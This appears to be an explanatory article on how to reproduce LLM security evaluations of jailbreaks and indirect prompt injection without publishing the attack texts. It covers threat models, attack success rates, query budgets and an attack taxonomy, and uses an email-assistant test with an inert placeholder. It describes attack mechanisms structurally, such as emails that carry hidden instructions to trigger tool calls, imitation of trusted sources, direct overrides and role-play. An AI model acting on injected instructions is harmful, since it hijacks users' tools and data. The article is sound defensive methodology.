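# Reproducing LLM Security Evaluations Without Publishing the Attacks

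## What an LLM security evaluation contains, and why parts of it are withheld

A security evaluation of a large language model (LLM) is a test in which researchers attack the model, or a product built around it, and count how often the attacks work. Developers consult the results when deciding whether to release a system, and risk managers and regulators also see the scores. A score deserves more trust once a second team has obtained it too. The second team would most like to have the exact text of the attacks, but that text would also help anyone who wants to carry them out. Some research groups therefore publish only a description of the test, which covers the attacker they had in mind, the kinds of attack they tried, and how they ran and scored them. They share the attack texts and logs only with people they have vetted.

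### The parts of a test

An evaluation might test an email assistant, a language model with access to a mailbox and a few tools, including one that writes a line to a log. A tester places an ordinary message about a meeting in the mailbox, with the string INERT-MARKER-01 in its text. The string is a harmless placeholder. In a real test, it would be replaced by an outsider's instruction to write the word HERON to the log. The user then asks for a summary of the day's mail. If HERON appeared in the log after a real test, the attack would have worked, because the user never asked the assistant to write it.

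This small case has all the parts of an evaluation. The *system under test* is the whole assistant, meaning the model plus the developer's instructions, mail search, filters and tools. The *threat model* defines the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources, and what counts as success. Here the attacker can send one email, cannot see the assistant's reply, and wants one word in a log. The *seed prompt* is the unwanted act in plain words ("write HERON to the log"), before anyone turns it into an attack. The *payload* is the exact text that carries out the attack, which the marker stands in for here. The *harness* is the software, with its settings, that delivers the message, sends the user's request and records what follows. The *transcript* is the record of one run, with its prompts, model outputs and tool calls. A *judge* then decides whether the attack succeeded, which a few lines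 of code can do here by checking whether the word is in the log.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest with almost exactly this design. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant whose user made the same request every time at a given difficulty level. To succeed, an email had to make the assistant call its mail-sending tool, at most levels with a fixed address and a fixed, harmless word. It counted as a full success only if the assistant's search retrieved it, the defences failed to flag it and the tool call had the right arguments. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct texts. About 29,000 of those texts triggered the tool, and about 3,000 of these also got past the defences.

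The *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, was roughly 14% of distinct texts on the looser rule and 1.4% on the stricter one. Both figures pool many pairings of model and defence, so they describe the contest as a whole and not any single product. The denominator matters as much as the rule. Suppose a tester tries ten payloads on each of ten tasks, and exactly one payload works on each task. The success rate is 10% if the tester counts attempts and 100% if the tester counts tasks. Real agents can show a similar gap. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested 19 models and found that most agents broke their policies on nearly all the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries per behaviour. That result is compatible with a success rate of a few per cent per attempt.

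Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, treat each success rate as a joint measurement of the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge. Changing any one of these can change the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between unlike quantities. A second team that wants to check a score therefore needs much more than the payloads. Without them, it may still have most of what it needs if the first team documented the rest.

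### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

The email case is an example of *indirect prompt injection*. The user is innocent, and a third party hides instructions in material that the user's assistant will later process. In a *jailbreak* the user is the attacker, and tries to get past the model's own safeguards, usually to obtain text that the model would otherwise refuse to write. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the jailbreaker's task as a search for a prompt $P$ such that

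$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True},$$

where $G$ is the harmful goal and $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the model's response. There is no third party in the formula, and no tool. There is also a middle term that causes some confusion. The US standards agency NIST, as *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* relays its definitions, uses *direct* prompt injection for adversarial input that arrives through the normal user interface, which overlaps heavily with jailbreaking.

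The two kinds of attack produce different records, which affects what can be published. A successful jailbreak transcript contains both the payload and the harmful answer, and either can be dangerous. It is also harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether a page of prose is harmful and addresses the goal. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. Simple string matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language-model judge agreed 90.7% of the time.

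A well-designed injection test can avoid both problems, because the transcript ends with an innocuous word in a log and the judge is a string comparison. The payload may still need to be withheld, because it can work outside the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contest emails in other settings, adapting the surrounding agent software or paraphrasing the attacks. The emails succeeded 37% of the time against a simplified coding agent and 28–45% of the time on file-management tasks. Anyone who has a payload that worked for a harmless goal can also try substituting a harmful one.

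### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

"Reproducible" can mean several things, and most of the argument about withheld payloads depends on which meaning people have in mind. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes a large share of computing research, defines three terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*. *Repeatability* means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. *Reproducibility* means that an independent group can get the same result with the authors' own artifacts, which include software, scripts, input data and raw output. *Replicability* means that an independent group can get the same result with artifacts it has developed completely independently.

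Older papers can mislead because ACM used to define "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records the swap, which ACM made to match usage in other sciences. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 carry the old sense. Under the same document, a second team must obtain the measurement "with stated precision", so in security work a claim to have replicated a success rate means little until someone has specified how close the two rates must be.

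In the email case, the original team repeats its test by running its harness again. A second team reproduces the test by running the first team's harness with the first team's payload. It replicates the test by building its own assistant and harness from the published description, writing its own payloads of the same kind, and checking whether HERON reaches the log about as often.

Even the first of these is harder than it sounds. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for attack research, warns that results can differ slightly between machines even when every random seed is the same. One cause is that prompts are grouped into batches for speed. For one small open model, batched runs gave the same 256-token output as one-at-a-time runs in only 19% of cases with a standard implementation and 71% with a corrected one. Commercial models also change over time. After Chao and colleagues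 released their attack texts, the success rate of one automated attack on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, and they thought safety patches were the likely cause. The earlier rate could no longer be reproduced, even with the published texts.

If a team withholds its payloads, only vetted people who receive them can reproduce the evaluation, though anyone can still replicate it by writing their own. The public then cannot find out why two results differ. If the original team reports 30% and the replicating team gets 12%, the second team may have written weaker payloads or built a different harness, or the first team may have made a mistake. Running the original payloads through the second harness would largely settle the question, but outsiders don't have those payloads.

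JailbreakBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard from 2024, was a response to this problem. Chao and colleagues objected that many studies were impossible to reproduce because they withheld their adversarial prompts, used closed code or depended on commercial models that kept changing. Websites where people had pooled jailbreaks had also gone offline. JailbreakBench therefore made sharing attack artifacts a condition of entry, and its website says they are "explicitly required for submissions". Each artifact contains the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries it needed. Entrants could attack any model, but the organisers suggested including two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2, so that all submissions would have targets in common. The requirement ensures that results can be reproduced in ACM's sense, at least on models whose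 weights anyone can download and keep.

### Misuse and contamination

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping its attack set private. The first is misuse, since a published payload saves an attacker the work of inventing it. The second is contamination, the loss of a test's value when its items enter training data or developers tune their systems against them.

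Chao and colleagues considered misuse and thought the risk acceptable. They argued that the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public and that search engines could supply most of the information their prompts asked for. They also expected developers to make models safer by training on the released prompts, and they showed the material to leading AI companies before publishing. These were reasonable points about a hundred chatbot behaviours in 2024, but the search-engine argument applies poorly to agents. Someone who hijacks an email assistant wants its access to the mailbox, which a search engine can't provide.

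The evidence for contamination is harder to interpret. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks, but the LLMail-Inject attacks succeeded 32% of the time. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the gap to benchmarks built from 100 to 1,000 template-based attacks, to which a defence can overfit. Some of the gap may also exist because the contest emails are harder. But a developer who can see a fixed set of test items can raise a model's score without making it more resistant to other attacks, and readers can't tell from the score that this has happened. Even JailbreakBench, despite its openness, barred entrants from using its judge while developing their attacks and defences, to prevent overfitting to the judge.

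The risks of misuse and contamination can end at different times. If a developer can fix the flaw that a payload exploits, the misuse risk from that payload may end with the fix, so an embargo until then is sensible. The fix does not prevent contamination, so a patched payload that is still in the test set has to stay private for as long as people use the test, or the organisers have to replace it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a plan to keep its 4,700 attacks as a private leaderboard and refresh the set through further competitions. Misuse risk can also outlast contamination risk. Once everyone has stopped using a benchmark, contamination no longer matters, but the payloads may still work on open-weight models, whose copies, as Maple and colleagues note, nobody can patch centrally.

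Sometimes reducing one risk increases the other. Giving payloads to the developer of the tested system is the obvious way to get a flaw fixed, but it is also the most direct way for test items to end up in training data. If a team says only that it withheld its payloads "for safety reasons", readers can't tell when it should release them.

### How much research teams release

Evaluators differ in how much they publish, from nearly everything to only methods and aggregate scores. Abdelnabi and colleagues released all 208,095 contest texts, along with the platform and the details of the defences, and Hong and colleagues released 445,752 jailbreak prompt pairs collected from 48 sources. Abdelnabi and colleagues contrast their release with that of a later competition, whose organisers published only a subset of the attacks they classed as lower-quality. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect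 Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a release with several levels of access. The evaluation kit is public except for the attack strings. The benchmark contains 2,679 attacks, and a subset aimed at open-weight models is also public. Outsiders may ask the organisers to run an evaluation on the full set. Participating companies receive the complete attack data for their own models and for the open-weight ones, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receive the full competition data. The MLCommons benchmark publishes its methods and aggregate results but no attack prompts.

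Using open-weight models for the public subset is ideal for reproduction, because the weights stay the same and anyone can rerun the attacks years later. But it seems like the wrong choice for preventing misuse, since nobody can fix these models' flaws for every user.

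## Writing a threat model that another team can implement

If a team withholds its payloads, a second team has to write its own, with the threat model as its main guide. A sentence such as "we test whether an email agent resists injection" is too vague to help much. Two groups could both follow it and get very different success rates if one sent a single clumsy email to an assistant with no filter and the other hired ten specialists for a month and let them practise on a copy of the assistant.

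Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaking as a triple,

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

Here $s$ is the success criterion, $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over the attacker's possible goals, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the conditions (the attacker's resources, information and constraints). A test only approximates $s$ and $\mathcal{D}$, using a judge in place of $s$ and a sample of seed prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. On this view, an attack success rate estimates a probability, much as an opinion poll estimates how a country will vote.

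A second team doesn't need the first team's private payloads if the threat model describes the population of attacks well enough for the second team to draw its own sample. Similarly, a second pollster doesn't need the first pollster's list of respondents, because a fresh sample of voters should give about the same answer. Most of the difficulty is in describing the population of attacks that well.

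### What goes into a threat model

The second team first has to build the target. If its only description is "an email assistant that uses model X", it must guess the model's exact version, the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the contents of the mailbox and the filters. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes ten AI applications, each at three levels of protection that a one-sentence description of the application would not distinguish. The first level has minimal security instructions. The second has more elaborate instructions and, where relevant, additional harmless text in the model's input. The third is the first level plus a check in which the same model acts as a judge.

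A threat model also has to state whether the attackers developed their payloads against the defended system. On Hong and colleagues' platform, a defence wraps the model, so every query passes through it, including those an attack makes while searching for a payload. Another team could search on the undefended model and try only the finished payload on the defended one. That team would probably get a lower attack success rate, but it could describe its test in the same words.

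Bazinska and colleagues draw the system boundary around a single call to the model. Their unit is the *threat snapshot*, which contains the entire text the model receives at one moment of an agent's work, a description of the attack, and a scoring rule. They treat the model as having no memory between calls, so the text is enough to recreate the situation. This makes it easy to swap models, and they compared 34. But a snapshot omits the permission checks and other software around the model, so its score applies only to the model, not the finished product.

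The attacker's goal also needs more detail than a category name. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier jailbreak study, by Chu and colleagues, had written to violate providers' usage policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Even without an attack, the models in the earlier study were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the 160 requests. A second team that had only the category names might write more clearly harmful requests and get a much lower failure rate. The same applies to injection tests, since an assistant may be more willing to write a word to a log than to forward its user's inbox to a stranger.

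Bazinska and colleagues specify the entry point with a function that takes a payload and the model's normal input and returns the poisoned input. To write this function, a team has to decide exactly where the payload goes. In one of their examples, the payload goes in a file of project rules that a coding assistant reads before it writes code. Without such a function, a second team testing an email assistant would have to guess whether the attacker controls the subject line, the body, an attachment or the sender's name, and whether the assistant always opens the message. In the LLMail-Inject contest, part of the attacker's task was to get the assistant's search to retrieve the email.

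A threat model should specify whether the attacker supplies text or *tokens*, the short chunks with numeric codes that language models process. Some attack programs search over the codes directly and can find sequences that no typed text would produce. *AdversariaLLM* reports that its stricter check, applied to 3,000 runs of one such attack, rejected 2% more candidate sequences than earlier software did, and that the problem affected 94% of the runs.

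Researchers usually sort the attacker's knowledge into three levels. A *black-box* attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a *white-box* attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a *grey-box* attacker has something in between, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each token. These labels are too coarse for a second team to work from. An attacker might know the system prompt but not the weights, or know that a filter exists but not what it blocks. A threat model is clearer if it lists the attacker's knowledge of the weights, the system prompt and the defences separately. It should also specify whether the attacker may develop payloads on a different model and then use them on the target, because that lets even a black-box attacker practise.

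*AdversariaLLM* records an attack's budget as the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. It reports the budget for finding a payload separately from the budget for using it. Some attacks use a lot of computation to find one payload and send it once, while others send nearly the same request thousands of times. Hong and colleagues include calls to any helper model in the query count, so a team can't hide work there. None of these figures measures human effort, which is a serious gap because Bazinska and colleagues regard attacks by people as the gold standard. A second team can't tell how hard to try unless it knows how long the original attackers spent.

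It also needs the *feedback rule*, which defines what the attacker learns between attempts. Ten emails written in advance are a different attack from ten emails that each respond to the failure of the last. Hong and colleagues also list adaptation by the defender. If the filter adapts to the emails it receives, even their order can affect the result.

The last parts of the threat model are the success condition and the exclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the accompanying code. A second team would have to guess what counts as a success and whether to divide by attempts or tasks. If the exclusions are missing, it may get a higher rate by using a method the first team never considered, such as hiding instructions in an image. Published work does set such limits. Bazinska and colleagues consider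 only text attacks and exclude conventional software flaws, and Hong and colleagues exclude attacks that need a specially trained helper model.

### The email test as a complete specification

The table below expands the one-sentence description of the email test into a specification that another team could implement. The numbers are illustrative, and the table contains no payload.

| Field | Specification |
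|---|---|
| System under test | An email assistant with a named model version, fixed sampling settings and a published system prompt. It can list mail, open mail and write a line to a log. One filter, with a stated version and threshold, screens every incoming message, including all the attacker's attempts. |
| Tasks | 100 test mailboxes, each with 20 ordinary messages from the same day. The user makes one request, for a summary of the day's mail. |
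| Attacker's goal | The assistant writes the word HERON to the log. |
| Entry point | The subject and plain-text body of one extra email, up to 2,000 characters. The assistant opens every message that passes the filter. |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows what the product does and that it has a log. The attacker does not know the weights, the system prompt or the filter's rules. |
| Budget | Ten emails per mailbox, each in a fresh session with one user turn. Thirty minutes of one writer's time per mailbox. Up to 50 calls to a named language model for help with drafting, and no other computation. |
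| Feedback rule | After each email the writer learns whether it succeeded, and nothing else. The writer may revise the next email. The filter stays the same throughout. |
| Success condition | The log gains an entry that consists of HERON and nothing else. A mailbox counts as a success for the attacker if at least one of its ten emails works. The team reports the share of mailboxes after one, five and ten emails, and the share of all emails that work. |
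| Exclusions | Attachments, images and links; several emails that work together; a malicious user; stolen passwords; flaws in the mail server or the code of the tools. |

If the judge accepted HERON anywhere in the log, it would count an entry such as "ignored a suspicious message that mentioned HERON" as a successful attack, even though the assistant resisted it. The feedback rule is generous to the writer, because a stranger who sends an email usually can't see the log. A stricter team could give the writer no feedback. Either choice is fine as long as the second team makes the same one.

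The knowledge field complicates replication because the second team needs the system prompt to build the assistant, but the attacker isn't supposed to have it. Anyone who builds the assistant will know more than the specification allows the attacker to know, so the team can have different people write the emails. Some details, such as the filter's version and threshold, could help a real attacker, so the authors may decide not to publish the whole table.

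### Threat profiles that software can read

A team can put much of this table into a file that its harness reads. Hong and colleagues, in the first version of their review, from October 2025, set out to turn assumptions that papers usually leave implicit into "machine-readable profiles". Their attacker model covers:

- the goal
- the level of knowledge
- the attacker's capabilities, such as the number of queries, control over the model's context and access to other models
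- how far the attack must avoid detection
- the pattern of interaction, which can be a single turn, several turns or indirect injection
- the budget in tokens, computation, time or money

The defender model covers the purpose of the defence, the point at which it acts, whether the defender already knows the attack, whether the defence adapts, and how much delay, extra computation or human help is allowed.

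Their platform, PromptSecurity, puts part of this into practice with settings files in JSON or YAML. A user names a model, an attack, a defence, a dataset and a judge, and the program checks that the file has the right structure. It treats every model behind a commercial interface as black-box, and a model on the user's own machine as white-box if the weights are stored with enough numerical precision. Some attacks need the weights to compute *gradients*, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. The program won't run these attacks against a black-box model. It also enforces query budgets and the providers' rate limits, and it saves the software versions, random seeds and settings with the results.

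The later version of the review describes experiments with 11 models, 21 attack settings and 10 defence settings, including "no attack" and "no defence". Of the 2,310 possible combinations, only 1,662 are compatible with the access that each attack and defence requires. A harness that didn't enforce the access rules might have run some of the other 648 and averaged together results for attackers with different powers.

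A program can enforce only some of the fields. In the email test, the harness could stop after the tenth email and reject any that are too long. It couldn't detect whether a writer had seen the system prompt or worked all weekend, so people would have to keep honest records of both. PromptSecurity also supports only single-turn conversations with the target, so it can't yet be used to test a threat model that allows ten turns. Hong and colleagues, who built PromptSecurity, complain that public collections of jailbreaks rarely record the attacker's capability or costs, but none of the five columns in their own public dataset records these either.

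### How the budget changes the result

Suppose that each email in the test has a 5% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $K$ emails works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^K.$$

The chance that at least one attack email succeeds is 5% for one email, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred, even though the assistant is equally resistant in all three cases. A report that attackers got into 40% of mailboxes could therefore describe an assistant that resists 95% of attack emails and received ten per mailbox, or one that resists only 60% and received one per mailbox.

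Measured rates can rise just as steeply. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with no jailbreak applied. When the model gave one response to each request, none counted as harmful. When it gave 100 responses to each, with the same sampling settings, a language-model judge classified at least one response as harmful for half of the requests. One of the researchers checked the responses informally and estimated the figure at about 42%.

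Still, a team can't measure the success rate for one attempt and calculate the rest with the formula, because real attempts aren't all independent and equally likely to succeed. For one thing, some tasks are easier than others. Suppose every email succeeds against 5 of the 100 mailboxes and none succeeds against the other 95. The average success rate per email is 5%, but after a hundred emails the attacker still has only 5% of the mailboxes. If half the mailboxes have a 10% risk per email and the other half have none, the attacker gets 33% of all the mailboxes with ten emails and can never get more than 50%. If the attempts on each mailbox are independent, uneven odds always make the result lower than the formula's prediction.

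Chouldechova and colleagues found that this unevenness matters in practice. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, including *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is. They drew 49 responses per request under each combination. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more of the requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, which becomes substantial over 49 attempts. Many requests that had often worked also became less likely to work, so the average barely changed.

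The outcomes of attempts on the same task also depend on one another. Ten emails that use the same idea will tend to fail together. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, sending one email ten times is only one attempt. A writer who learns from failure may do better on the tenth email than on the first, but a provider that blocks suspicious senders could prevent any email after the third from succeeding.

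Bazinska and colleagues propose modeling an attack with several stages as a chain of threat snapshots, one for each required step. Multiplying the steps' success rates can underestimate how often the whole attack succeeds, because a payload that passes the first step may be unusually likely to pass the others. If each of three steps succeeds half the time, multiplying gives one in eight, but the true figure could be much higher.

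The safest approach is to measure success at several budgets and publish the whole curve. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this, along with testing the plain requests with the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some of those methods' apparent success may have come from having about 50 tries.

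### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. The second condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate accurately estimates the quantity it is supposed to represent. A judge that makes different mistakes on different systems can violate this condition even if both teams use it.

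Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison between two jailbreak methods. One method, generation exploitation, samples responses to the same request under many settings. The other, GCG, uses gradients to find a string to add to the request. The reported success rates on one Llama 2 model were 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG. But generation exploitation had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and GCG had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked. GCG might still have the lower success rate on that test, but we can't tell from the published figures.

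Nguyen and colleagues tested whether changing the budgets would change the ranking. They compared two attacks on Vicuna, an open model. DeepInception puts the request inside a science-fiction story, and the other attack rewrites the request repeatedly. In the first comparison, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. Rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When each attack was limited to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% of requests and rewriting on 16%.

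The study covered only three small open-weight models, 50 requests and eight attacks, and this comparison used just one of the models. The researchers didn't repeat the complete experiment or claim statistical significance. With 50 requests per attack, the choice of requests alone could plausibly produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, but the observed gaps were 32 points in one direction and 50 in the other, so the reversal is probably real for these two setups. The comparison doesn't show that the number of responses caused the reversal, because the second test also cut the number of separate searches from five to one.

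Hong and colleagues use a stricter rule, treating two results as directly comparable only if every component of the test and all relevant settings match. That works well for automated attacks, because a second team can run the same program with the same settings and get fresh payloads. It doesn't work for emails that people wrote, where the teams have to assume that both sets come from the same population. This is why the time limit, knowledge and feedback rule need so much care.

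Even then the two results will differ somewhat. If the true success rate in the email test is around 50%, a sample of 100 mailboxes gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on each team's result and about 14 points on the difference between them. Two teams that followed the specification could easily report 45% and 55%. Differences in the writers' skill would add to this variation. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error, but it wouldn't make the results comparable if one team counted emails and the other counted mailboxes.

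### Attackers who adapt

Bazinska and colleagues argue that static collections of attacks miss the context of a particular application and can't adapt to it. They also say that no openly available method generates strong attacks, so people have to create them manually, which doesn't scale. One could extend their argument to threat models. Real attackers don't stop after ten emails or respect a list of exclusions, and they will try something else once a developer has defended against everything in the specification.

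I think this argument succeeds against a fixed list of payloads, but mostly fails against a fixed budget and feedback rule.

A list of attack strings only tests whether a system resists those strings, and a developer can train against them. The email specification contains no strings, so a team can run it again next year with new writers, who will have the same ten emails and thirty minutes but can use what attackers have learned since. Threat snapshots can also be reused with new attacks, because their insertion and scoring functions accept any payload.

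The snapshots in the benchmark by Bazinska and colleagues can be reused, but its attack set will age. They collected 194,331 distinct attacks through an online game based on the snapshots, and tested all 34 models on a fixed set of those attacks. Players could adapt their attacks to the scenarios in front of them, but nobody adapts the fixed set when a new model comes out. Someone could use the same snapshots to collect a new set, but they would have to run the game again.

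Reruns have a weakness too, because the attackers change along with the system. If the attack success rate on the email test rises from 20% this year to 35% next year, the assistant may have become weaker or the attack writers may have become better. Rerunning the old payloads would help tell which, provided the developer hasn't trained on them. If the old payloads work about as often as before, better writers are the more likely cause. The original team therefore has a reason to keep its payloads, even though they would be a poor test by themselves.

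The system boundary may also go out of date before the budget does. If the developer lets the assistant open attachments, attackers gain an entry point that the old specification excludes, and a good score on the old test is no evidence that it is secure. The team then needs to update the threat model and give it a new version number and date, so that readers don't compare results from the two versions as if they came from the same test.

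## Describing attacks in a catalogue without printing payloads

A threat model defines which attacks a test allows, but it doesn't record which ones the team tried. Two teams could follow the email specification exactly, yet one might use its thousand emails on variations of a single trick while the other tries a dozen unrelated tricks. An *attack catalogue* lists the attacks a team tried and describes each one without printing its text. Someone who has only the catalogue should be able to write new attacks of the same kind and decide whether another team's attack belongs under the same heading.

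### What an entry contains

Each entry needs a fixed identifier because researchers use different names for the same attack. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found 29 names for GCG, the gradient-based attack that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss. An entry can list other names beside the identifier so readers can match it to earlier papers.

The *mechanism* is the reason the attack might work. "The email imitates a source that the assistant trusts" is a mechanism because it suggests what new emails should have in common and which defences might stop them, whereas "injection by email" names only a channel. The mechanism is also different from the method of finding payloads. Iyer and colleagues classify GCG by how its strings work. Details of the search that finds those strings belong in the part of the entry on how the team generated its attacks.

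The entry also lists the entry point, such as the body of an email, and the *preconditions*, which are the conditions that must hold for the attack to be able to work. For example, the assistant has to open the email and have permission to write to the log. If a precondition isn't met, the attack fails, but that isn't evidence that the assistant would have resisted it. Maple and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why encoded requests had a low success rate in their benchmark, since a model that can't decode a request will give a harmless answer. A team could check whether the model can decode requests by sending it a harmless message in the same encoding.

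*Parameters* are the features the team varied, such as the length of the email, and the entry should give their ranges. Some parameters are too useful to an attacker to publish. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms only in structural terms and leaves out parameters that would make an attacker materially more capable. One compromise is to publish the range the team searched and keep the best setting private.

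The entry also needs the number of *instances* (distinct payloads) and how the team generated them. Otherwise readers may confuse payloads with templates or recorded successes. For example, a security scanner in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) had two templates for extracting a system prompt. It sent each template to several addresses on the target and added follow-up requests, so the two templates could produce up to 12 recorded successes, which a reader who saw only the total might mistake for 12 different attacks.

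The sign of success should be something the harness can observe, such as a new log entry. Maiorano also recorded the outcome he expected from each template against each level of defence, and fixed these records before the first run. This makes it harder to adjust the catalogue later to fit the results.

If an attack has a public source, its entry should cite the source and describe the evidence for the attack. Promptfoo's public database of attacks lists the access an attacker needs, the systems affected, and whether anyone has documented an independent reproduction, which is useful to know before choosing an attack for a test. For one attack on a Llama 2 model, nobody had documented one.

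The last field is a *sanitised example*, which shows the form of the attack with an inert marker in place of the instruction. The full entry below describes one mechanism in the email test, with illustrative numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MAIL-02, version 1.0. No other names. |
| Mechanism | The email imitates a source that the assistant may trust more than an outside sender. |
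| Entry point | The plain-text body of one incoming email. |
| Preconditions | The email passes the filter. The assistant opens it while preparing the summary and can write to the log without asking the user. The model can read English. |
| Parameters | Length of 200 to 2,000 characters. Instruction in the first, middle or last third of the body. Four kinds of imitated source, which the private record lists. |
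| Instances | 312 distinct emails, sent to 58 of the 100 mailboxes. Nine people wrote them under the time limit and feedback rule in the threat model, with drafting help from the language model named there. |
| Sign of success | The log gains an entry that consists of HERON and nothing else. |
| Public source | None for these emails. The LLMail-Inject contest is a public example of a similar test. |
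| Sanitised example | Subject: Thursday's meeting. Body: We have moved to room 4. INERT-MARKER-01. See you there. |
| Withheld materials | The 312 emails and their transcripts, stored under the same identifier. |

The sanitised example can also serve as a control. It contains no instruction, so the log should stay empty when a second team sends it through its own harness. If HERON appears anyway, the team has found a fault in its harness or judge before sending any real attacks.

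### The MLCommons taxonomy

Readers still can't compare two catalogues if every team invents its own headings. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, developed a common set of headings for single-prompt jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues searched research databases and practitioners' collections for attacks published between 2015 and 2025. They drafted a tree of categories and revised it until each attack fitted exactly one of the lowest-level categories, or *leaves*.

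The tree has four families, each with two categories. The eight categories contain 17 leaves in total.

| Family | What the attacker manipulates | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The wording or spelling of the request, while keeping its meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding Abuse | The way the text is encoded or packaged | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
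| Overt Carriers | The rules or role that the prompt openly asks the model to adopt | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition & Ordering | The arrangement of parts within the prompt | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

Four of the leaves are in the Perturbation family. Two are plain perturbations, which people edit by hand for one prompt. These are local paraphrases and small changes to characters. The other two are transfer perturbations, which an attacker intends to reuse across many prompts or models. These are adversarial triggers, strings that an attacker can attach to many requests, and paraphrases that work in many settings.

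The first placement rule is to classify an attack by its mechanism, not by the harm it aims at. If an attacker disguises a request about fraud and a request about weapons in the same way, both attacks belong under the same leaf. The harm needs a separate label, because any mechanism can serve many harmful goals.

The developers also base each division in the tree on a single criterion, which they state in one sentence. For instance, they divide plain perturbations by the size of the edit, which can be a few characters or a phrase. If they had defined one leaf by the size of the edit and another by the language of the prompt, a misspelled French prompt could fit both.

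Each attack belongs to exactly one leaf of the catalogue, chosen by its dominant mechanism. If no mechanism clearly dominates, the current version doesn't cover the attack. Every leaf has a definition, an example, and cues for which attacks to include and exclude. Maintainers can add a leaf for a new mechanism, but they shouldn't move older attacks into it, because that would change the meaning of earlier results.

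### Why placement rules help two teams agree

Suppose a prompt contains two misspelled words and asks for its answer in a rigid form. Without placement rules, one team might file it under misspelling, another under formatting, and a third under both. If the attack succeeds, the three teams will report different success rates for the same categories, even though they ran the same test. The rules require each team to decide which mechanism dominates and file the prompt only under that one. If the form takes up most of the prompt and the misspellings look accidental, all three will probably choose "wrappers and schemas". Using a single label also prevents a team from counting one attack twice and claiming broader coverage than it has.

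Deciding which mechanism is dominant still requires judgement. A team could remove one mechanism at a time and check whether the attack still works, but the result might vary between models, and then the label would depend on the target. Leaving out attacks with no dominant mechanism avoids this problem but makes the catalogue less complete, since people who write attacks by hand often combine several ideas.

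Maple and colleagues want membership in a category to depend only on observable properties of the prompt, but they separate plain from transfer perturbations by how the attacker produced the text and whether it was meant for reuse. A person and a program could write the same paraphrase, so annotators who see only the text would have no basis for choosing between the categories. They would also need the part of the catalogue entry that explains how the team generated its instances.

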